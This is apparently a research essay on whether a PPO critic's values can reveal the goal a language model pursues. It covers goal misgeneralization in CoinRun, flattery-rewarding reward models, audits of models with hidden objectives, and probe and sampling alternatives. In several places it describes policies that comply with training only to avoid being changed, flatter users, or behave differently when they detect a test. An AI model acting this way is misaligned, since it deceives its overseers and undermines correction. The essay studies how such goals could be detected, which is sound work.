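Three policies could give every token the same probability on every training prompt and still pursue different goals. One pursues what the reward favours. Another pursues a proxy, a different goal that coincides with the reward on those prompts. The third has an unrelated goal and complies because training would otherwise change it. All three produce the same responses with the same scores and penalties, so the critic's loss and the values that minimize it are the same in each case. If the critics also start from the same weights and train on the same random samples, they end up identical. An auditor who had only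 the critic could not tell which policy it was trained with.

On prompts outside the training set, the three policies can behave differently and earn different average rewards, so their true values can differ too. But the critic has no returns from those prompts, so nothing in its training data separates the three policies.

A proxy goal that matches the true goal in every training situation is an extreme case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one whose optimal behaviour is similar to the true goal's in *most* training situations and radically different in some new ones. If the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare in training, a policy that pursues the proxy loses little reward, and standard training may produce such a policy.

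Suppose a policy pursues a proxy that differs from the reward on 2% of training prompts, and it earns 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.98. An accurate critic would give the 2% values near 0, and an auditor could look for what those prompts have in common as a clue to the policy's goal. But the auditor could find the same prompts from the logged rewards, without a critic, and a low value also fits a policy that has the right goal but can't do the task.

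### A reward model that favours flattery

A user asks for comments on a short story. The reward model gives an honest critique a score of 1, and the same critique a score of 2 if it opens with undeserved praise. If there is no KL penalty and nothing else affects the score, the true value just before the opening is $1 + p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy opens with praise. The value rises to 2 if the policy praises the story and falls to 1 if it doesn't.

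| Probability of opening with praise | Value before the opening | Change after praise | Change after a plain opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 1.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 |

If the critic's value jumped by 0.9 at flattering phrases across many prompts, an auditor would have good reason to suspect that the reward model gives flattery higher scores, which would be a valuable discovery about the content of the reward.

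It would leave open which goal the policy pursues. The policy might aim to produce flattering text, to please the user by flattering them, or to achieve something else, flattering only to avoid being changed. If a user wrote that unearned praise upset them, and training had included no such requests, the first policy would still praise the story and the second would not. The third policy's behaviour might depend on whether it took the conversation to be part of training. On the training prompts, all three have the same $p$ and the same row of the table.

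The table also shows that the jump nearly disappears when the policy opens with flattery 99% of the time, because the value before the opening already accounts for the praise to come. The auditor would have to give the critic a plain opening and look for the fall of 0.99, but only 1% of the critic's training responses at that stage would have had a plain opening.

A real critic might show no change even at 10%. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a fault it calls value flattening, in which PPO critics preserve differences between responses but fail to track changes within a response. If the critic's value stays the same across a flattering phrase, it could therefore mean that flattery doesn't affect the reward, that the policy almost always flatters, or that the critic isn't tracking changes within the response.

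*What Values May an AI Learn?*, a January 2026 post in an introduction to AI alignment on LessWrong, predicts something similar for an imagined chatbot trained on human feedback. Its critic might begin by checking whether the user is likely to reply with words like "great" or "amazing". Later it might learn to lower its value when the chatbot's text conflicts with what the chatbot believes, which would amount to valuing honesty. But human raters can punish only the falsehoods they notice, and they sometimes punish true statements they think are false. The post therefore predicts that the critic will come to value agreement with the user's beliefs instead, since this predicts reward better than honesty does and is about as simple to compute.

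The imagined critic has access to the chatbot's internal activations, including its predictions about the user. A critic that receives only text can learn that raters reward agreement, but it has no direct way to distinguish a lie from a mistake when a statement is false.

### Actor and critic in CoinRun

A critic outputs a number for any input, including inputs outside its training data. Many functions fit the training returns about equally well but disagree elsewhere, so the critic's output there depends on which function the network happened to learn. Researchers have compared a critic's choice with its policy's in a video game.

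In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, the game that Hilton and colleagues had used to interpret a critic. The character starts at the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right end beside a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

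To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its average values on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also computed how sensitive the value was to each pixel. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although the direction of the effects was hard to interpret.

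Langosco and colleagues varied whether the coin was there, which is a stricter test of its role than the attributions in *Understanding RL Vision*, where coins usually raised the value. Attribution divides the value of a single image among its parts, and in normal levels that image contains the wall as well. The two teams also trained different agents, so their critics may have differed.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. They reasoned that if the actor pursued what the critic valued, the agent should stop at the wall or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, at about the 35th timestep. They concluded that the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned the intended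 goal of getting the coin.

The critic's values did not depend on the coin, and neither did the policy's behavior, so a developer who relied on the critic could have noticed the problem before anyone moved a coin. But the critic's values peaked at the wall, which would have led the developer to expect, wrongly, that the agent would stop there.

The disagreement is less surprising given what the two networks learned from. During training, an agent next to the wall was about to touch the coin, so the critic's high value there was a correct forecast. The episode ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent never practised staying by the wall, and PPO had reinforced moving right. PPO does not make a policy seek out the highest-valued states when it acts, so "the critic's goal" is a loose term for the pattern in the critic's forecasts. The experiment shows that this pattern can be a poor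 guide to where the policy will go.

A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reproduced the agent's preference for the end of the level but did not repeat the comparison with the critic. It also found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level produced agents that could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had seen a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. A small number of situations that separate the two goals can therefore be enough to change which one the policy learns.

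Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

Their own method, a proprietary algorithm, took the original levels and unlabelled images from the new ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. Both fit the training rewards, so the training data didn't determine the goal, and a person had to choose between them. An ordinary critic outputs only one set of values, with no sign that another set would have fit equally well.

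Other internal signals may also come too late to serve as a warning. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes.

No one seems to have published a comparable test on a language model. One could take a model trained with a reward for flattery, give it a request from a user who dislikes praise, and compare the critic's values after a flattering and a blunt opening to the reply. One could then check which opening the policy is more likely to produce. Results from a game with a single reward and a small network are not enough to predict how often the opening with the higher value would differ from the more likely one.

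*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides some related evidence from mathematics. It takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run, freezes it, calibrates its values and uses them as the only reward for further training. The policy at first did better than one trained by PPO with a program checking its answers, but then lost the gain, probably because it moved toward responses unlike those in the critic's training data, where a high value no longer meant a high chance of being correct. If so, the critic no longer reliably predicted the training reward, whatever goal the policy was pursuing.

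### Shared and separate networks

In the argument from three policies, the critic's only input was text. A value head on the policy's network instead receives the policy's activations, which could differ between policies that write identical responses.

A policy that aims to please the user might represent the user's likely mood, while one that aims to produce flattering text might represent only how flattering the wording is. Both features predict the reward, so a value head that shares its policy's network could come to rely on whichever feature that network provides. When a user dislikes praise, the two policies' value heads might then give different values to the same flattering sentence, and the difference would come from the policies. A value head that shares the policy's network could therefore carry information about the pursued goal that no separate critic has.

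A policy that complies to avoid being changed would be harder to detect this way. It might represent whether it is being trained, but that fact never varies during training, so it doesn't help predict the reward, and training wouldn't push the value head to use it.

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the actor and critic were small networks on top of the same image-processing network, yet they generalized differently, so sharing a network doesn't guarantee that the two will agree. Hilton and colleagues had found some overlap between the heads in their own shared network, where deleting the features that detected buzzsaws made the agent run into more of them. The two heads can thus use the same feature for some purposes and different features for others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they might diverge because the actor needs features that help it choose actions,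 while the critic needs features that predict returns.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To decide whether to accept a part, the actor only needs to know if it is defective. To predict the return under the best policy, the critic needs to know how many parts remain, because each one offers another chance of reward. Even a perfect critic could therefore fail to represent whether a part is defective, which is the feature the policy acts on.

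They then trained agents with shared and separate networks on 16 games, and measured how much information each network's internal representation contained about quantities such as value and the agent's most recent action. In PPO, separating the networks raised the information about value in the critic's representation by 41% and reduced the information about the most recent action by 48%. In the actor's representation, information about that action rose by 23%. The critic also specialized in details of particular training levels, which the actor's representation tended to omit. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already identified this mismatch as a cause of overfitting when the actor and critic share a network.

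One of Garcin and colleagues' results seems to point the other way. After separation, information about value rose by 37% in the *actor's* representation too, although nothing trained the actor to predict value. They traced the rise to the critic's effect on the policy's updates, which had led the agent into situations that contained more information about value. The actor was not extracting a larger share of it. A separate critic can therefore influence what a policy does without the two representing the world in the same way.

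The critic's design therefore matters for language models. OpenAI's 2019 system had a value head on the policy, which is the kind of RLHF critic most likely to have reflected its policy's internals, if any did. The argument from three policies applies in full to the separate critics that became standard from 2020. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* reports that information about value can be recovered from a language model's own activations, so that information would have been available to a value head. It is unknown whether value heads generalized the same way their policies did.

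### Models that run without a critic

*What Values May an AI Learn?* also objects to looking for a language model's goals in a critic, because current language models have no separate actor and critic and instead learn to reason toward goals, starting from patterns in human text. Its example of a system with a separate critic is a chatbot that outputs a proposed reply only if the critic gives it a high value, and otherwise looks for a better one. The critic therefore determines what the chatbot pursues. The post considers this an advantage for alignment because such a system has an identifiable "goal slot".

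On this view, any goals a deployed language model has must be in the policy, since nothing else is running. The objection is correct about what controls the model's behavior, and it also applies to models trained with PPO, because their critics took no part in choosing tokens. The argument from three policies shows that a critic's training data cannot reveal the pursued goal. The other reason to expect a connection would be that the policy uses the critic when it acts, and the objection rules this out.

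Commenters on the post disagree about how well a critic would generalize in a system that used one. One argues that a world model is likely to form natural concepts because it has to match a rich environment, while a critic only has to match a single number. Another replies that the critic takes its inputs from the world model, which biases it toward the same concepts, and that a single number can convey a lot over the course of training. RLHF critics partly fit the second description because they began as pretrained language models and so had many human concepts available. That makes it more plausible that a person could understand what a critic responds to, but it doesn't connect those concepts to the policy's aims.

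A defender of the critic can accept all this and still claim that it was useful as an early warning. In the flattery example, when the policy opens with praise only 10% of the time, someone who reads a sample of its responses will mostly see honest critiques. But an accurate critic's value estimate would already jump by 0.9 at the praise. A batch of 512 responses would include about 51 with praise, which gives the critic some examples to learn from. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely, so the jump also predicts how the policy will change if training continues. A developer could correct the reward model before flattery became common.

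This is a good reply, but it rests on reward content and expected return. It predicts what training will reinforce, and the three policies would all learn to flatter at the same rate. The warning also requires a critic that tracks changes within a response. A developer who already suspected flattery could get the same warning from the reward model by scoring finished critiques with and without the praise. The critic's advantage would be greatest for flaws nobody had thought to look for.

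### A test with a planted objective

An experiment could measure how much a critic reveals about the goal a policy pursues. Researchers would give several copies of a language model different known goals, such as producing flattery or pleasing the user. They would train every copy with PPO on the same reward model, using only prompts where the goals lead to the same behaviour, and save the policies and critics. Auditors who didn't know the goals would try to identify them.

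PPO might alter or erase a planted goal. To check that each policy still had its planted goal, the researchers would need a hidden set of prompts on which the goals require different behaviour, like the levels with moved coins.

Two audit studies come close to this design. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and asked teams to discover its objective. The successful methods included analysing the model's internal features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching its training data, but none used a PPO critic.

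In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted the behaviours by fine-tuning on example conversations or on documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. None of these steps uses a critic, so there was none to give the auditor. Someone could train a critic for these models afterwards, but they would have to choose a reward, and the critic's values would show how well each model did by that reward.

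*AuditBench* used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor and gave it different tools in different runs. With only ordinary chat, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to write varied text for the target to continue, it did so in 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped on some models but did less well overall than the best prompting tools.

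These results suggest that a test with a critic should ask auditors to identify the purpose of a model's flattery. The auditor reliably found flattery by chatting, because the models displayed it in ordinary responses, so detecting it would show little about the critic. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the auditor, who might underuse them or be unable to separate signal from noise. Showing that a critic's values correlate with a planted goal would therefore not establish that they help an auditor find it.

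The test would also need to control for what a critic reveals about the reward. Every auditor could have the policy and the reward model. Some would also receive the policy's own critic, and others a critic from a copy with a different goal. If both critics helped equally, the benefit would come from what they revealed about the reward. An advantage for the matching critic would mean that it contained information about its own policy. By the argument from three policies, a separate critic should give no such advantage, as long as the policies behave alike in training. A value head on the policy's network might or might not give one.

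## Whether the same reading can be had without a critic

A developer who trains a model with GRPO has no critic to read, but still has the policy, some kind of reward, and usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Each can supply part of what a critic might have shown.

### Studying the reward directly

When a program computes the reward, anyone can learn what is rewarded by reading the code, without a critic. If the program only compares the final answer with a stored one, they can see that a lucky guess earns as much as a valid derivation. It is harder to predict which shortcuts a policy will find.

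A reward model has no written rule to read, so researchers have to study it by experiment. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the complete answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000. A reward model's scores are meaningless in the middle of a text, but this was not a problem here because each answer was a finished response.

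Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear unusually often in the responses that human raters reject as unsafe. A critic would have been unlikely to reveal this bias, because it learns only from what its policy writes, and a policy would rarely answer that question with one of those words.

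They also compared the reward models with 1.8 million human choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. Over more than 7,000 items, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, 0.55 means two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, but the disagreement among the reward models doesn't depend on them. Finding out what a policy's training favoured therefore requires studying the particular reward model that trained it.

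Part of the disagreement comes from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put 54 variants of the question to the same ten reward models. They used psychologists' lists of words for agency (individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "friends"). When the question was positive, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based one, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

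The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families on the same human judgements. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models, trained by a somewhat different method, differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

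What a reward model scores highly depends partly on its base model. A developer who kept the human judgements but lost the reward model could train a new one from a different base and find that it rewards different things. This weakens one part of the view that little was lost with the critic. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* argued that the critic was redundant because all the information about reward comes from the human judgements.

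Scoring every possible answer also becomes impractical once answers are longer than one token, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers. Even a complete list of scores would not show how likely a particular policy is to get each one.

### Reading the policy's own activations

The expected return depends on the policy, so researchers have looked for it in the policy's activations. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from a larger network's activations. An early paper in this area, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), looked inside language models for what they had learned from feedback.

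*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* introduces POISE, a method that replaces the critic in training with a probe. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe is a linear regression with 5,123 inputs. Three of them measure how uncertain the policy's token choices were, and the rest are the policy's activations at one layer, averaged separately over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten of its reasoning. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the probe learns to predict the reward of one response from the activations of the other. It therefore estimates how often the policy succeeds on that prompt, not whether a particular response is correct.

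The researchers compared the probe with a separately trained critic as large as the policy. On held-out mathematics problems, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.870 with the policy's success rate over eight attempts, and the critic's at 0.676. Across 20 combinations of policy and dataset, including a 120-billion-parameter model, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the lower average error in 16.

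The comparison favoured the probe, because the critic read only the prompt while the probe also had activations from a full response. In a separate test on mathematics, a probe restricted to prompt activations had a correlation of only 0.569, while one restricted to reasoning activations reached 0.821. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore have come from the extra text.

POISE did slightly better in training than PPO with an ordinary token-level critic. Its average score over 17 benchmarks was 58.1 against 57.2 for the Qwen model, and 49.9 against 49.3 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. So a small probe can replace the critic in training. But the probe gives only one number per prompt, so it can't show which sentence of a response went wrong. The paper leaves token-level values to future work.

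Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, came closer to token-level values. They trained a probe to predict from the activations at each token whether the policy would reach a correct answer. They then removed the probe's inputs one by one, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe stayed roughly as accurate with less than 1% of its inputs, which they call "value neurons".

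The information was weak at the start of a response. Before the policy had written anything, the probe's AUC for telling solvable questions from unsolvable ones averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for ranking the questions by length alone. At the end of the response, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

To test whether the policy used these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in one layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. When they removed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Removing value neurons from one of these layers hardly affected accuracy on questions that only required recalling a fact.

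These neurons clearly matter for mathematics, but that doesn't show that they represent value, because a policy would also fail if it lost neurons it needed for calculation. Long solutions may also be easier to disrupt than short factual answers, because one error can ruin everything after it. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

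A second probe predicted how much each paragraph changed the policy's chance of success, which is close to what someone would want from a critic. The researchers measured these changes by sampling continuations, and trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3. Its task was therefore easier than that of the critics in *TPPO*, which also had to get the direction of smaller changes right. When the probe chose the best of four candidates at each paragraph, average accuracy on MATH500 over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. This is good evidence that activations contain information about progress within a solution, although training the probe took many sampled continuations.

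Both of these methods train their probes on the reward, so they measure expected return by design. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) tried to find a more general measure of whether a model is on the right track. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B and took the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule. They subtracted the average activation before the point where that paragraph satisfied the rule from the average after it, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

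The axis also worked for tasks unlike the game. Activations along it were higher when the model wrote that its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and fell just before it wrote words like "Wait" and changed course. They were higher for correct code than for the same code with bugs. When Jiang and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations, it backtracked less often and wrote fewer comments in its code. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. These two interventions are better evidence of a causal role than removing neurons is, because the behaviour changed in the way the researchers' interpretation predicts.

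The axis might also give information about the pursued goal, since it does not depend on a particular training reward. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over the others in a list. The preferred word had the highest value on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The activations therefore showed a trained preference in models that never had a critic, though in most trials another word still had the highest value.

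Another result suggests that the axis measures confidence more than desire. The preferred word's value did not rise when the word appeared in the user's message, and raising an option's value in the message did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis probably reflects how confident the model is in its own course. A policy that flatters to please the user and one that flatters to avoid being changed could therefore both have high values while their flattery is working. Jiang and colleagues propose using the axis to measure goals but have not tested whether a model trained to be misaligned gives higher values to misaligned actions.

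### Sampling continuations

Without a critic, anyone with the policy and the reward can estimate expected return by sampling continuations. Suppose an auditor wants values at ten points in a 500-token response and samples 256 continuations from each, averaging 250 tokens. The policy must generate 640,000 tokens. A critic would give values at all 500 positions in one pass over the text.

If the reward is 0 or 1, 256 continuations give a standard error of at most 0.03. The standard error of a change between two points is up to 0.044, because both estimates are noisy. An auditor could therefore be reasonably confident only of changes larger than about 0.09. Detecting a change of 0.02 with the same confidence could take 5,000 continuations per point.

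The compute needed is manageable for a single response that someone already suspects. Covering all 500 positions would take 32 million tokens, and checking ten positions in each of 512 responses would take about 330 million. If the value drops sharply once and stays low, an auditor can find the drop by testing about nine positions, starting in the middle of the response and halving the remaining stretch each time. This doesn't work if the value rises and falls repeatedly.

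Sampling has some advantages over a critic. Its errors shrink predictably as the number of continuations grows, and it works for any saved policy, however the developer trained it. The auditor can also read the continuations. If a summarizer's expected reward rises after it copies a sentence, for example, the auditor can check whether the policy goes on copying.

An auditor can also use the same continuations to study more than one question. After sampling 256 replies to a user who dislikes praise, the auditor can count how many flatter the user anyway, regardless of their reward-model scores. A critic predicts only the reward it learned from. The most direct evidence about which of two goals a policy pursues is its behaviour on prompts where those goals lead to different actions, and collecting that evidence requires only the policy. The auditor still has to think of the right prompts, and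 a policy that behaves differently when it detects a test could give misleading results.

### Comparing the policy with its reference copy

Computing the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities takes one pass through each model and no further training. But the log-ratio tracks changes in value exactly only for an optimal policy, and real policies are not optimal.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the log-ratio could guide a model's choice of steps. At each paragraph of a MATH500 solution, they chose the candidate whose probability had risen most from the base model to the trained one. Average accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice, so for these models the log-ratio did not help find steps that lead to correct answers. The comparison did not include a PPO critic, so it doesn't show that a critic would have done better.

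The log-ratio can also be large for tokens that both models would almost never write. Suppose training raises a word's probability from 10% to 60%, and a meaningless token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million. The log-ratio is 1.8 for the word and 9.2 for the meaningless token. An auditor who ranked the whole vocabulary by log-ratio would find such tokens at the top. The problem is smaller within a response that the policy wrote, because the policy rarely chooses such tokens.

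In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the first model and $q$ the probability under the second. The word in the example now scores 0.63 and the meaningless token almost zero. To test the formula, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. When they compared instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, with Llama as the second model.

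The weighting makes the score more useful, but the score no longer equals the reward implied by the two models' probabilities. It shows where the models differ most in what they would visibly write. An auditor can use it to find which habits training has changed, but not which tokens lead to more reward.

A critic would reveal a habit early in training, and the log-ratio would reveal it later. In the earlier flattery example, suppose the reference policy opens with praise 10% of the time. At the start of training, an accurate critic's value already jumps at praise, but the log-ratio is zero. Once the policy opens with praise 99% of the time, the critic's jump has almost vanished and the log-ratio has risen to 2.3. The log-ratio can therefore still show the habit after training, if a copy of the reference policy survives.

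The log-ratio has a further advantage on unfamiliar prompts because it compares what the two models would actually do, whereas a critic's value for a prompt unlike its training data is an extrapolation. If two policies with different goals behave differently on a new prompt, at least some of their log-ratios will differ. But log-ratios can't distinguish the goals of policies that behave identically on that prompt any better than a critic could, because the log-ratios will be identical too.

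### What the critic itself cost

*VinePPO* puts the extra memory needed to train with a 7-billion-parameter critic at about 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter. Running a finished critic takes much less memory, since its weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But a developer who now uses GRPO would have to train the critic, a second large network, just to read it.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main gap |
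|---|---|---|---|
| PPO critic | Expected return at every token | Training a second large network, then one pass per response | Often wrong about changes within a response |
| Reward model or checking program | Reward content | One pass or check per finished response | How well the policy will do |
| Probe on the policy's activations | Expected return, or confidence | Labelled examples, then almost nothing beyond the policy's own pass | Little evidence at the level of single tokens |
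| Sampled continuations | Expected return, or the frequency of any behaviour | 640,000 generated tokens for ten points in one response | Small changes |
| Log-ratio | What training changed in the policy | One pass through each of two models | Rewarded behaviour that the policy has not yet learned |

The claim that no other source gave this reading with so few resources is therefore only partly true. The critic was never the best source on what earned reward, which one can study in the reward model or the checking program. In most tests, a linear probe estimated how often a policy succeeds on a given prompt at least as well as the critic did, using a tiny fraction of the memory. The critic's values also gave a record of training stages whose weights nobody keeps, but a training program could record those stages by saving the log-ratios it computes for the KL penalty, or the predictions of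 a probe like the one in POISE.

PPO's critic forecast the reward at every token without extra sampling, for rewards based on human preferences as well as verifiable ones, and no substitute has yet been shown to do all of this. Xu and colleagues' first probe also gives a value at each token, but it predicts whether the answer will be correct, and they tested it mainly at the start and end of the response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* leaves open whether a probe could predict the noisier scores of a model that judges responses.

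An auditor looking for unsuspected problems could use a critic to scan thousands of responses for sudden changes in value, then sample continuations only at those points. But this saves effort only if the flagged points are more often worth checking than points chosen at random. If the critic were as unreliable on local changes as the conventional critics in *TPPO*, the auditor would waste much of the sampling on false alarms.
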